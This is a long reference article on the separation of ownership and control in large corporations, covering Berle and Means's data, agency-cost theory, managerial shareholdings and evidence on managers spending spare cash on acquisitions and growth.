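# Separation of Ownership and Control and Managerial Entrenchment in Corporations

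## How large companies came to be run by people who own little of them

Ownership and control of a company are separated when the people who own its shares do not decide how it operates. This is usually true of the largest companies in the United States and Britain, where a chief executive may control assets worth tens of billions of dollars, close factories and buy competitors while owning well under one percent of the shares. People who study artificial intelligence now ask about this arrangement because some of them expect AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions over many steps on someone's behalf, to hold little power so long as they own nothing. They can compare that expectation with the long record of what company managers have done with other people's property.

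### Shares, boards and control

A company divides its ownership into shares, each of which normally carries a vote and a claim on the profits. A person's stake is the fraction of the shares they own. Shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints a chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business with a team of senior managers. Economists call the shareholders principals, because the work is done for them, and the managers agents, because they do it with delegated authority. A manager whom the shareholders cannot readily dismiss is called entrenched, meaning protected from removal or discipline beyond what good performance would justify.

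Control is harder to define than ownership. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, the economist Means (1931) distinguished between having an interest in an enterprise, having power over it, and managing it day to day. When a child inherits a business, for example, the child has the interest and the child's guardian has the power. For practical purposes, Means defined control as belonging to whoever can actually choose the board or a majority of it. Under that definition, a person can control a company without owning any shares.

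### Why small shareholders stay passive

Shareholders who dislike the managers can in principle vote for a different board, but small shareholders have little reason to try. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and one shareholder owns 0.01% of it, worth $1 million. She is convinced a better chief executive would make the company worth 2% more, or $200 million. If she campaigns for a change and wins, she gains $20,000, and the other shareholders gain the remaining $199.98 million without doing anything. Studying the accounts, hiring lawyers and writing to tens of thousands of strangers would cost her far more than $20,000. Voting costs less, but one vote in ten thousand almost never decides an election. She does better to ignore the matter or sell her shares. Every other small shareholder is in the same position, so nobody acts, even when together they own the whole company.

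Means described how this passivity hands control to the managers. A shareholder who does not attend the annual meeting can either skip the vote or sign a proxy, a form that transfers the vote to a committee. The managers pick the committee, whose votes elect the directors, so the managers "can virtually dictate their own successors." The closest parallel he could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope selects the cardinals who select the next Pope.

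Shareholders did revolt, but doing so was expensive, and the people in control could charge their own costs to the company. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. tried to remove the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, who had refused his request to resign. Rockefeller held 14.5% of the votes and had one of the most famous names in the country. He still had to hire eminent lawyers and write to the other shareholders for support, and four days before the election both sides reportedly claimed a majority. He won with 59% of all the votes outstanding. Means wondered whether anyone with less prestige could have won with the same stake.

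### The first measurements

People worried about managers handling other people's money long before the modern corporation existed. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) begins its history with Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 about the directors of joint-stock companies, the shareholder-owned firms of his day. Because these directors were "the managers rather of other peoples' money than of their own," Smith did not expect them to watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners in a private firm. He thought some negligence and waste would always result. Economists now call such losses agency costs.

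Systematic evidence had to wait until 1932, when Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. They took the 200 largest non-financial corporations in the United States, ranked by assets: 42 railroads, 52 utilities and 106 industrial companies, which between them held nearly half of all non-financial corporate wealth. For each they tried to establish who could choose the board. Where no person or small group held roughly 20% of the votes, and no legal arrangement gave anyone a majority, they classed the company as under management control. Means's article of the previous year gives this breakdown:

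| Type of control | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their combined wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management control (no dominant holder) | 44% | 58% |
| Legal device (such as non-voting shares or chains of holding companies) | 21% | 22% |
| Minority control (a dominant stake of less than half) | 23% | 14% |
| Majority ownership | 5% | 2% |
| Private ownership (about 80% or more in a few hands) | 6% | 4% |
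| In receivership | 1% | negligible |

The legal devices could give people with a small investment control of very large companies. The Van Sweringen brothers owned the controlling interest in a holding company that controlled a second company, which controlled a third, and so on down to the railroads. With less than $20 million, they controlled eight major railroads that had combined assets of over $2 billion.

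Berle and Means's data did not quite support their claim of a revolution in property. The legal historian Cheffins points out in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation* that they put only 88 of the 200 companies under management control, and had direct evidence for only 21 of those that no shareholder held 20%. Some of the other 67 were doubtful cases in which they presumed that the managers were in charge. Each of the rest had a dominant shareholder that was itself a corporation they had already classed as management-controlled. Means admitted that many of his percentages rested on "careful guesses," pieced together from industrial manuals and newspapers.

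His best-documented case, the Pennsylvania Railroad, was extreme, though. Congressional investigators had traced its shares through brokers and nominees to their true owners. The largest holder had 0.34%, the twenty largest together had 2.7%, and no director or officer had as much as 0.1%. Companies with no significant shareholder certainly existed in 1929, but it remained uncertain how common they were.

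The Temporary National Economic Committee, which Congress and President Roosevelt had set up to investigate the concentration of economic power, soon produced better figures. It used its legal powers to identify the twenty largest shareholders of each of the 200 largest non-financial corporations in the late 1930s. Its 1940 report found that only 61 had no centre of control. Families controlled 77, other corporations 56, and families and corporations jointly 6. On this evidence, most of these companies still had an owner in charge, usually one with a minority stake.

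The economist Robert Gordon challenged that reading in 1945 by reworking the committee's numbers, as Cheffins and Bank (2009) recount in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* He set aside 24 companies, nearly all of them majority-owned subsidiaries, which left 176. The committee had found a dominant group in 118 of these. In 60 of those 118, the group held less than 30%, and in 33 of the 60, two or more families or corporations shared the holding. Gordon concluded that probably fewer than a third of the 176 companies were controlled by a small, compact group through its own shares. Much of the disagreement was over whether to count several families with separate holdings as one owner.

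### How the large stakes broke up

Whatever the position in the 1930s, management control became more common over the next thirty years. Mabel Newcomer found that by 1950 at least three-quarters of the chief executives and chairmen of large companies owned less than 1% of their company's voting stock. Robert Larner repeated the Berle and Means study with data for 1963 and classed 75% of the 500 largest companies, and about 85% of the 200 largest, as management-controlled. He had lowered the threshold for minority control from 20% to 10%, which made it harder for a company to count as management-controlled, so a looser test cannot explain the rise. But Philip Burch, who required only a 5% family stake and a seat on the board, judged 43% of 300 large industrial companies in 1965 to be probably under family control.

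Cheffins accepts that company size helps explain the separation of ownership from control but finds the explanation incomplete. For a long time most writers thought size alone was enough, because a very large company needs more capital than one family can supply, and it needs professional managers, few of whom are rich enough to buy a serious stake. Yet by the early 1990s German and Japanese companies with dominant shareholders were competing very well against American ones. Growth explains why companies hired professional managers, but a founding family can hire them without selling its shares, so growth does not explain why the owners gave up their stakes.

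Several circumstances in the United States help explain why large shareholdings shrank. Depression and war made them less attractive. Between 1942 and 1947 the federal government taxed income above $200,000 at 86.5% or more but taxed gains from selling shares much more lightly, which gave wealthy families good reason to sell. A 1935 law gradually broke up the chains of holding companies in the utility industry. After the war companies bought each other in growing numbers, often by issuing new shares, which diluted the founders' stakes.

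The law professor Mark Roe argues that American politicians, mindful of popular distrust of financial power, kept large financial institutions from buying the blocks that the families sold. They did so with rules that discouraged banks, insurers and investment funds from holding large stakes in single companies. Other scholars credit the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which forced companies to disclose their finances and so may have made small investors willing to buy shares. That theory does not fit the timing well, since the number of shareholders stayed flat for about two decades after the reforms. Cheffins doubts that a definitive explanation is possible, and the evidence he assembles points to several causes.

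### Who owns large American companies now

Managers' stakes kept shrinking in the following decades. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's *Managerial Ownership Dynamics and Firm Value* (2008) found that managerial ownership at American firms fell on average in every year from 1988 to 2003. Dunshee's *CEO Stock Ownership* (2019) reported research by the data firm ISS Analytics on the Russell 3000, an index that covers most of the American stock market by value. Most chief executives controlled less than 1% of their companies, and only 2% had a controlling stake. Holdings are smallest at the largest companies. Guerdon Associates' *Do CEO shareholdings matter?* reports that 74% of chief executives in the S&P 500, the index of large American companies, have less than 0.5% of the voting rights.

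Averages are higher, presumably because a few founders with very large stakes pull them up. *CEO ownership and firm value* puts the average chief executive's holding at 3.6% of the firm between 1992 and 2007. Company size makes an even bigger difference. In 1995 a listed company's directors and officers together owned an average of 21% of its shares across some 4,200 companies, but only 1.5% in the largest 420.

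A tiny fraction of a huge company's shares can be worth a fortune to its chief executive yet have little effect on a shareholder vote. The chief executives in the 1992–2007 sample held shares worth $108 million on average, in 2000 dollars. Most large companies also require some ownership, but they set the minimum as a multiple of salary. In a 2025 survey by NASPP, an association for stock plan administrators, 84% of companies required the chief executive to hold stock worth at least five times salary. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Holding Power* (2025), the median S&P 500 chief executive has outstanding share awards worth 2.2 times a year's target pay.

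In the 1950s and 1960s individuals owned most American shares directly. By 2008 households held 36%, and institutions such as pension funds, mutual funds and insurers held most of the rest. Index funds, which buy shares in every company in a market index, have grown fastest. They held 4.6% of the S&P 500 in 2005 and 13.9% in 2017, according to Cheffins. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street dominate that business, and by 2015 their combined holdings would have made them the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 companies.

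### Whether dispersed ownership is a myth

The finance scholar Clifford Holderness denies Berle and Means's claim that ownership is dispersed. He collected the filings of 375 randomly chosen listed companies by hand and found that 96% had a shareholder with 5% or more. In those companies, the largest block averaged 26%, and just over half of these blocks belonged to families.

Cheffins and Bank reply that Holderness's sample included companies of all sizes, and that small companies have always had more concentrated ownership. Among the 500 largest American companies in the mid-1990s, another team found that 61% had no shareholder with a stake of at least 10%, and 86% had none with at least 20%. Size cannot explain the whole discrepancy, because in a broader count of companies on the New York Stock Exchange, 49% had no shareholder with even 5%. Cheffins and Bank acknowledge that Holderness's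 hand-collected data may be better than the commercial databases others used. His result is a good reason not to describe American companies in general as lacking large shareholders. It is much weaker evidence against the same claim about the very largest companies, which is the only claim Berle and Means supported with data.

The other argument is that a small number of institutional investors now have effective control of many large companies. In 2016 the five largest together held an average of 21% of each of the twenty largest American companies that had no controlling shareholder, and the fifty largest held 44%. The law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon observe that the representatives of these institutions could fit around a boardroom table. They concede that institutions seldom start campaigns themselves, but activist hedge funds, which buy a modest stake and press for change,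 can make proposals for the institutions to vote through.

Cheffins answers that institutions do not necessarily use the votes they hold. A fund manager who spends money on improving one company shares the gain with every rival that owns the same stock, and an index fund has even less reason to spend because it competes mainly on low fees. In Britain in the mid-1990s, the 25 largest institutions typically held a majority of a public company's shares, and even they were reluctant to intervene. Activists mostly avoid the largest companies. Of 319 major campaigns at American companies in 2016, only 5% targeted one worth more than $10 billion. Institutions have certainly gained a capacity to act together that the scattered shareholders of 1932 never had. But up to 2018, when his evidence stops, they rarely used it, and managers with very small stakes went on making the decisions.

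Large companies in most of the world do not fit this account. Across listed companies in 85 countries in 2012, the largest shareholder held 31.5% on average. In 13 of 16 continental European countries, at least half of large listed companies had a shareholder with at least 25%. Britain and the United States are exceptions. Ma and Shleifer link the difference to law. Where courts and regulators cannot stop those who control a company from diverting its money, outside investors expect to lose, financial markets stay small, and founding families and other large shareholders keep control. As legal protection improves, ownership can spread among people who have no say in how managers use their money.

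## Why a small ownership stake changes what a manager does

The most blatant way for managers to harm shareholders is to divert the company's money, which economists call self-dealing or tunnelling. This can be outright theft, or it can be less direct, as when a manager has the company buy supplies at an inflated price from another business he owns. Ma and Shleifer distinguish three other harms. Managers may put in less effort than an owner would, because most of the return on their effort goes to other people. They may spend company money on perquisites that bring them comfort or prestige, such as a lavish office. And they may expand the company beyond the size that is best for its owners, because a bigger company gives them more power and respect, and usually more pay.

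### Why each problem needs its own remedy

A stake restrains a manager only if his share of the cost exceeds what he gains. A manager who owns 5% of the company loses five cents on every dollar it wastes. If a dollar spent on thicker carpets gives him three cents' worth of pleasure, he won't buy them. If he diverts the dollar into his own bank account, he gains a dollar and loses five cents. Even with 90% of the shares, he would come out ten cents ahead. Ma and Shleifer therefore think a modest stake or bonus can curb perquisites and needless investment, but only very powerful and expensive incentives could discourage diversion. Berle and Means, who saw diversion as the main danger, relied on the law to stop it.

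The remedy for low effort is to tie a manager's rewards to results, since no court can order a manager to search harder for good ideas. Such rewards have worked less well against excessive growth. By 1986 the economist Michael Jensen had concluded that incentive pay and boards were failing to restrain it. He wanted companies to pay out their spare cash as dividends, or to borrow so much that debt payments absorbed it, before managers could spend it on expansion.

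Ma and Shleifer regard these remedies as complementary, because laws that protect investors from theft do not make managers work hard or stop expanding. The remedies do little about incompetence, which the law professor Marks (1998) separates from bad incentives. A larger stake would make an incompetent manager care more about the results but would not make him better at the job.

### What a dollar of perquisites costs the manager

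In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) concentrated on perquisites, which is spending that a manager enjoys but that does nothing for profits, such as a handsome office or supplies from a friend's business. They imagined a founder who owns all of his company and runs it himself. Each dollar he spends on perquisites lowers the company's value by a dollar, and he bears the whole loss. He therefore stops when one more dollar would give him less than a dollar's worth of pleasure.

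When a manager who owns a whole company sells some of the shares to outsiders, he keeps a fraction, α. A dollar spent on perquisites still lowers the company's value by a dollar, but his own shares lose only α of that. If he keeps 95% of the shares, a dollar of perquisites costs him 95 cents, so he keeps spending until the last dollar is worth only 95 cents to him. The smaller his stake, the more he spends on perquisites.

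A worked example shows how fast the problem can grow. Measure everything in thousands of dollars, and let F be the company's spending on perquisites. Suppose this gives the founder pleasure worth 100·ln F, where ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula each doubling of the spending adds the same amount of pleasure, about 69, so further luxuries matter less and less to him. His share of the cost is αF, and he chooses F to make the difference as large as possible:

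100·ln F − αF

A small increase in F brings the manager pleasure at a rate of 100/F and costs him α per unit. He stops increasing F where the two rates are equal, which gives F = 100/α.

| Founder's stake | Spending on perquisites | Fall in company's value | Founder's extra pleasure | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 69 | 31 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 230 | 670 |
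| 1% | 10,000 | 9,900 | 461 | 9,439 |

The last three columns compare each case with sole ownership. Selling half the company does little harm, because the founder values the additional luxuries at more than two-thirds of their cost. With a 1% stake, he spends an extra $9.9 million on luxuries he values at less than $0.5 million. Most boards would object long before spending reached that level. The exact figures depend on the formula, but the pattern is the same for any formula in which each extra dollar of luxuries brings less pleasure than the last.

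### Why the founder pays for the problem

People who buy the founder's shares can anticipate this. Suppose the company would be worth $20 million with no perquisites, but is worth $19.9 million while the founder owns all of it and spends $100,000 on them. He offers 90% of the company for sale. Buyers who expect his spending to stay the same will pay 90% of $19.9 million, or $17.91 million. Once he holds only 10%, however, he spends $1 million on perquisites. The company is then worth $19 million and the buyers' shares are worth $17.1 million, so they have overpaid by $810,000.

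Better-informed buyers will offer only $17.1 million. The founder ends up with that sum plus shares worth $1.9 million, which makes him $900,000 poorer than before the sale. Jensen and Meckling proved the general result that if buyers correctly anticipate how the manager will behave, the founder bears the whole fall in the company's value. He may sell anyway, because the cash lets him spread his risks or pay for investments he could not otherwise afford.

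Since the founder bears the loss, he has good reason to let outsiders restrain him. Jensen and Meckling divide agency costs into three parts:

- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to observe and limit the agent, through audits, budget rules or pay plans.
- Bonding costs are what the agent spends to assure the principal of his good conduct, for instance by paying for an audit himself or signing away some of his discretion.
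- The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would serve the principal best.

Suppose a $100,000 audit system could hold the founder's perquisites to $300,000 when he owns 10% of the company. The company's value would then be $300,000 lower than under sole ownership, of which $100,000 is the monitoring cost and $200,000 the residual loss. Without the audits, it would be $900,000 lower. The founder gives up some luxuries, but his net loss drops from $670,000 to about $190,000, so he agrees to the audits. In Jensen and Meckling's model, it makes no difference who pays the auditor, because the founder bears the cost through the share price either way.

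Some waste remains because, at some point, further monitoring costs more than it saves. Jensen and Meckling deny that this makes the arrangement inefficient. They argue that calling it inefficient means comparing it with a world in which monitoring is free, which is no more sensible than calling an economy inefficient because iron ore isn't free.

Jensen and Meckling's defence is strongest when the shares are first sold. Buyers can lower their price only for problems they foresee, so if a manager becomes harder to control ten years later, whoever holds the shares then takes the loss. The model also leaves out dismissal. Its outside shares carry no votes, and Jensen and Meckling leave the right to hire and fire the manager to a future paper. They do observe that agency costs rise with the cost of replacing him, and that these costs will be small where his job needs little specialised knowledge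 of the company and others can easily judge his work.

They suspected that lost effort did more damage than perquisites, because a manager with a small stake may not bother to look for profitable new ventures or learn about new technology. Ma and Shleifer also consider perquisites minor compared with the other agency problems.

### How much of his own money a chief executive has at risk

Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that an American chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. They counted pay, options, shares and the risk of dismissal, so the figure is equivalent to owning about a third of one percent of the company. At that rate, a chief executive who wasted $10 million of the company's money on a jet would lose $32,500. Although chief executives held only small stakes, their shares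 gave them stronger incentives than their pay or the risk of dismissal did. Jensen and Murphy's *CEO Incentives* (1990) added that chief executives' total pay varied no more than that of ordinary employees.

Murphy recalls that the two of them found this surprisingly weak. They considered whether executives' dislike of risk or the difficulty of measuring performance could explain it, but thought political pressure was a more plausible cause. Congress, unions and the press objected to very large rewards, which discouraged boards from offering them.

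Others doubt that the incentives were weak. Ma and Shleifer imagine a chief executive whose entire fortune is a 5% stake, worth $50 million, in a $1 billion company. Making a $100 million investment that returns nothing would cost him $5 million, a tenth of his fortune, and they find it implausible that the prestige would be worth that much to him. Few executives keep all their wealth in one company, but in Swedish data the average chief executive had 45% of his wealth in the company he ran. At that proportion, the same investment would still cost him 4.5% of his fortune.

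Demsetz (1983) made a similar point with American figures in *The Structure of Ownership and the Theory of the Firm*, which compared the combined holdings of directors and managers between 1973 and 1982. At ten of the largest manufacturers, they owned an average of 2.1% of the shares, worth $152 million. At ten manufacturers too small for the Fortune 500 list, they owned 32.5%, worth only $66 million. *Are CEOs Really Paid Like Bureaucrats?* followed chief executives of the largest American firms over 15 years and found that their wealth responded very strongly to performance once changes in the value of their shares and options were included.

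Whether a small stake deters waste depends on how large the waste is relative to the company. A chief executive who owns 0.1% of a $50 billion company has a $50 million fortune in its shares. If he wastes $5 billion on an acquisition, he loses $5 million, just like the man in Ma and Shleifer's example. If he wastes $10 million on a jet, he loses only $10,000, and he might well think the jet is worth it. The personal-wealth objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that managers knowingly make ruinous investments. It is a much weaker reason to expect them to be careful with amounts that are small for the company, or to turn down a large acquisition they have persuaded themselves is a good one.

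Boards gave executives far more shares and options in the 1990s, and the results changed Jensen and Murphy's minds about some of their advice. They had expected options to replace part of the salary and bonus. Companies added them on top instead, and chief executives' pay at S&P 500 companies tripled in less than a decade, after inflation. Murphy also came to see that executives who hold shares have strong reasons to beat analysts' profit forecasts by a little, if necessary by manipulating the accounts, and to keep quiet when they know the shares are overpriced. Many of the companies caught in the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, including Enron and WorldCom, had relied unusually heavily on options, though Murphy does not say that the options caused the scandals. Rewards tied to the share price align a manager's interests with shareholders' only while the price reflects what the company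 is really worth.

### Separating proposals from approval

Companies whose managers own very little of them have survived and grown for a century, which would be odd if a small stake usually led to waste on the scale in the table's last row. *Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) tries to explain why such companies survive. Part of the explanation is that the separation has benefits. Investors can spread their savings over many companies, so no single failure ruins them, and a company can choose managers for their skill, even if they couldn't afford to own it.

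The rest of Fama and Jensen's answer concerns how these companies make decisions, which they break into four steps: proposing, approving, carrying out and monitoring. When a chief executive wants to buy a competitor, he and his staff draw up the plan, and the board accepts or rejects it. If the board accepts, the managers complete the purchase, and the board judges how it went and sets their rewards. Managers find it harder to benefit themselves at the shareholders' expense when other people have to approve their plans. Lower down, senior managers check their subordinates' proposals in the same way, and colleagues learn things about each other that can reach the board.

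In a small business, one or two people often have all the relevant knowledge, and dividing the steps of a decision among more people would waste it. Fama and Jensen argue that because these people make every decision, they usually own the business as well. An outsider would not be safe investing in it without some other protection, such as a family tie.

As evidence, Fama and Jensen point to other organisations in which decision-makers do not bear most of the financial consequences. Nonprofits and large professional partnerships, such as accounting firms, also have boards or committees that approve and monitor important decisions. Mutual fund investors are further protected because they can withdraw their money on demand, which takes assets away from managers they dislike without a vote or a takeover.

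This requires the people who approve decisions to be independent of those who propose them. Fama and Jensen accept that managers usually nominate the outside directors when things are going well, and that directors who are also managers tend to have the most influence. They still expect outside directors to be diligent, because most have senior jobs elsewhere and a reputation for judgement to protect. If the board still fails, someone can buy the company and replace the people in charge.

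They also predict that a company in which one executive actually controls every step will suffer in competition. However, as Jensen and Meckling had pointed out, competition will not eliminate a wasteful company if its rivals all waste at least as much. The survival of large public companies is good evidence that they do better overall than the available alternatives, but they could still be losing a great deal to their managers.

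### Ownership as a choice

Demsetz argued that investors and founders choose how concentrated a company's ownership should be, and that bad choices put the company at a competitive disadvantage. A founder who keeps all the shares has no outside shareholders to disagree with, but he must supply all the capital and carry all the risk. If the business needs to be very large, selling shares to thousands of people may save more on the cost of capital than it loses through weaker supervision. The company is then worth more with dispersed owners, even though its managers waste more. Small shareholders have less control, but they run less risk and don't have to watch the managers.

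Demsetz also doubted that owners who run their own companies are especially thrifty. In his later years, Henry Ford indulged a taste for dominating the people around him while his company declined. His lieutenants were unhappy but couldn't stop him because he owned the company. Demsetz thought a publicly held company would probably have stopped him sooner. An outside shareholder doesn't enjoy the comforts of the office and cares only about the profit. If he can see what the managers are enjoying, he can insist on paying them less in return. He loses only from what they hide, and dispersed ownership makes hiding easier.

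Demsetz explains why we shouldn't expect every company to have a large owner, but he assumes that investors can choose freely, whereas taxes and regulation helped break up the large American holdings. Ford's case also shows that a large stake can make a bad manager impossible to remove. Demsetz's main point still makes the evidence harder to interpret, because if owners choose the manager's stake to suit the business, companies with large and small stakes will also differ in other ways. Simply comparing their performance therefore cannot show the effect of the stake itself.

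## Whether managers spend company money on growth for its own sake

A company sometimes has more money than it can profitably invest in its own business. Managers acting for the owners would return the surplus to them, but many economists expect managers to spend it on excessive growth, or empire building. Studying what managers do with spare money tests their motives more directly than comparing companies whose managers own large stakes with those whose managers own small ones.

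### What managers gain from a bigger company

Growth brings managers more power, respect and pay, and it also creates senior posts they can fill by promotion. Jensen (1986) observed in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* that companies tend to reward middle managers with promotions instead of annual bonuses, which requires a steady supply of such posts.

Growth can also make managers' jobs safer, because a company that operates in several industries can survive the collapse of one of them. Shareholders with diversified savings gain much less from this. A manager may also expand the company in directions that make him harder to replace.

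The link between pay and size doesn't prove that growth raises pay, since bigger companies may hire more capable people. Acquisitions are a more direct test, because the company grows suddenly under the same chief executive. Harford and Li (2007), in *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Acquisition Performance*, found that when a merger left the buyer's shareholders worse off, its chief executive was still better off three-quarters of the time. New grants of shares and options more than made up for the fall in the value of his existing ones. This weakens the argument that a manager with a fortune in company shares would never make a bad acquisition, though it doesn't show that these executives made the acquisitions to raise their pay.

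### From sales targets to spare cash

The economist William Baumol proposed in 1959 that managers try to maximise sales while earning enough profit to keep shareholders content. Suppose a company can earn $100 million on sales of $1 billion, or $90 million on sales of $1.2 billion. If shareholders will tolerate $90 million, Baumol's manager chooses the higher sales. According to Ma and Shleifer, Baumol did not regard this as a problem.

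Robin Marris argued in 1964 that the threat of takeover limits how fast managers expand a company. In his model, managers want to grow quickly, but spending on unprofitable growth leaves less to pay shareholders. The share price then falls, and someone may buy the company and dismiss them, so they grow only as fast as they safely can. In the same year, Oliver Williamson argued that managers also value a large staff, perquisites and investments they can choose freely. He expected them to spend heavily on these when profits were high and to cut back when competition or a recession reduced profits.

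Jensen argued that the problem would be worst in companies with large free cash flow, which he defined as the cash left after a company has funded every investment worth making. Suppose a company has $1 billion to spend in a year, but only $400 million of it can go into projects that earn more than shareholders could get elsewhere at similar risk. The other $600 million is free cash flow. Shareholders could earn 10% on it elsewhere, but the managers put it into projects that return 6%, or $36 million a year indefinitely. At a 10% discount rate that income is worth $360 million, so the shareholders have lost $240 million. The loss is easy to miss because the company's profits have still gone up.

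A fast-growing company has little free cash flow and must keep raising money from investors, who get a chance to examine its plans each time. A profitable company in a mature or shrinking industry can avoid this scrutiny because it doesn't need to raise money.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. The price of crude oil rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, or 28% of the total for 200 leading American companies. But consumption had fallen, drilling cost more, and the industry had more refineries and reserves than it needed. Existing wells were very profitable, but new exploration on average was not. A study of 30 large oil companies estimated that each dollar they spent on finding and developing oil produced from less than 60 cents to 90 cents of value. From 1975 to 1981, oil companies' share prices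 tended to fall when the companies announced more exploration and to rise when they announced less. In other industries, investors generally welcomed higher investment.

The oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, Exxon an office equipment maker, and Arco, Amoco and Sohio each bought a mining company. Jensen ranked these among the least successful acquisitions of the decade, though he partly blamed bad luck, because the minerals industry collapsed soon afterwards. He gives strong evidence that the oil industry overspent but weaker evidence of why, since managers who sincerely expected oil prices to keep rising would also have kept drilling.

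### What companies did with money from lawsuits

Wasteful spending is hard to tell from sensible spending because companies usually have plenty of cash when business is good, which is also when investment is profitable. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, avoided this problem by studying companies that won money in court. They began with 110 companies that had won or lost awards and kept the eleven that best suited the test. Each lawsuit concerned past events or products that mattered little to the current business, so winning it did not create new opportunities. The awards were large, usually more than the company's annual operating income.

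Most of the eleven had poor prospects. The median company's shares and debt had a market value of only 52% of the book value of its assets. Economists call this ratio Tobin's Q, and a value well below 1 suggests that a company should not buy more assets of the same kind. Managers who served their shareholders would have paid out most of the money. The table shows how the median company used the award, after taxes and legal fees, over roughly the next three years. Each row is a separate median, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

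| Use of the award | Median, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Extra investment in existing operations | 6% |
| Acquisitions of other businesses | 101% |
| Increase in dividends | 0% |
| Purchases of the company's own shares | 29% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Increase in long-term debt | 15% |

Most of the companies borrowed more instead of paying down their debts. The weakest ones acquired businesses in unfamiliar industries. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, acquired oil wells and a debt collection business, and within two years it had disposed of two of its three new businesses. Companies that bought back shares mostly bought them from large outside shareholders who might have challenged management. Howell, for example, bought out members of the founder's family while the founder's son, who was chief executive, raised his own stake from 30% to 53%.

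Costly outside finance can explain some of this. A company may be unable to fund a good project because investors can't tell how good it is, and a windfall then lets the company go ahead. Jamesbury, a maker of mechanical equipment, started building a new plant after its award, and its market value rose by more than the award itself. Blanchard and colleagues accept that Jamesbury may have been short of money for a worthwhile project. They doubt that the other companies were, as those companies invested little in their own businesses and closed large parts of them.

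Three of the eleven companies made no significant acquisitions, and all three merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a company holding a lot of cash attracts buyers, so a manager who wants to stay independent has to spend it. They conclude that managers were mainly trying to keep their companies alive and themselves in charge, so they may have wanted size only as a means to that end.

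Eleven companies, most of them in trouble, cannot show how managers usually behave. They also weren't typical of the largest corporations, because management owned 14.5% of the shares at the median company. That high ownership makes the result more troubling in one respect, because even managers with a substantial stake did not pay the money out.

### When oil money ran short

If managers spend spare cash on weak businesses, those businesses should suffer when the cash runs out. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, tested this using the 1986 collapse in oil prices. In 26 companies that owned both oil and non-oil businesses, divisions whose own prospects did not depend on oil cut investment relative to their industry medians. The cuts were concentrated in divisions that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985.

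In a reply titled *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, the Federal Reserve economist Schnure (1997) denied that most of these companies were short of money. Cash flow rose in 1986 at six of the 26, including Mobil, which still cut its capital spending by $329 million. Seven others cut spending by far more than their cash flow fell. As a group, the companies increased their dividends and held 25% more cash and securities than a year earlier. Only 5 of the 39 non-oil divisions had invested more than their pre-tax income in 1985, whereas 69% of comparable companies had.

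Schnure's totals include spending on oil, which fell with the oil price, so they do not explain why the other divisions cut back. But they make it hard to argue that a shortage of cash forced the cuts. They are also evidence against the idea that managers spend whatever cash they have, because these managers had plenty and were saving it or paying it out.

*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* examined 165 diversified conglomerates in 1979. Their divisions in industries with poor prospects tended to invest more than independent companies in the same industries, and their divisions in promising industries tended to invest less. This pattern was strongest where the top managers owned little of the company. Headquarters seems to have spread money across divisions instead of sending it where it would earn the most. That is wasteful, but it is not quite the same as wanting the whole company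 to be bigger.

### Acquisitions by companies with spare cash

Most larger studies judge an acquisition by how the buyer's share price moves in the few days around the announcement, after allowing for market movements. Harford (1999), in *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions*, used this measure and found strong support for Jensen. In a sample of 487 acquisitions from 1977 to 1993, companies with unusually large cash reserves were more likely to attempt acquisitions and to buy outside their own industry. They destroyed seven cents of value for every dollar of excess cash they held, and their operating performance fell after the mergers.

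Later work has challenged both the result and the explanation. Gao and Mohamed (2018), in *Cash-rich acquirers do not always make bad acquisitions*, reproduced Harford's pattern for 1984 to 1993 but found that buyers with more cash did better on average over the whole period from 1984 to 2012. The advantage came mainly from companies that would have found it difficult or expensive to raise outside money, and could use their cash reserves to take good opportunities when they came. They also found some evidence that spare cash led to worse acquisitions where shareholders had little power over managers, but not where the company also had trouble raising money.

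Overvalued shares are another possible explanation for a fall in the acquirer's share price. A chief executive who thinks his company's shares are worth less than their market price can use them to pay for another company. If investors suspect he is doing this, the share price may fall even if the acquisition is a good one.

Lie and Liu (2018), in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, compared how buyers paid in 2,785 deals between 1985 and 2015 to test whether investors were reacting to wasted cash or to overpriced shares. Among buyers that paid only in cash, where waste should have shown up, the size of the reserve made almost no difference to investors' reaction. Among buyers that paid only in shares, each additional ten percentage points of assets held as cash went with a fall of about 0.6% in the share price. Investors have especially good reason to think a company's shares are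 overpriced if it pays with them despite having plenty of cash. Lie and Liu also found that large reserves did not make acquisitions more likely or the merged company's operating performance worse.

Failed bids provide a check on this reading. *Cash is King* (2011) examined unsuccessful bids from 1980 to 2008. After a failed cash offer, the target's shares stayed about 15% above their earlier price, but after a failed offer of shares they fell back to it. The paper interprets this as evidence that cash bidders had found undervalued companies, while bidders who offered shares were exploiting the high price of their own stock.

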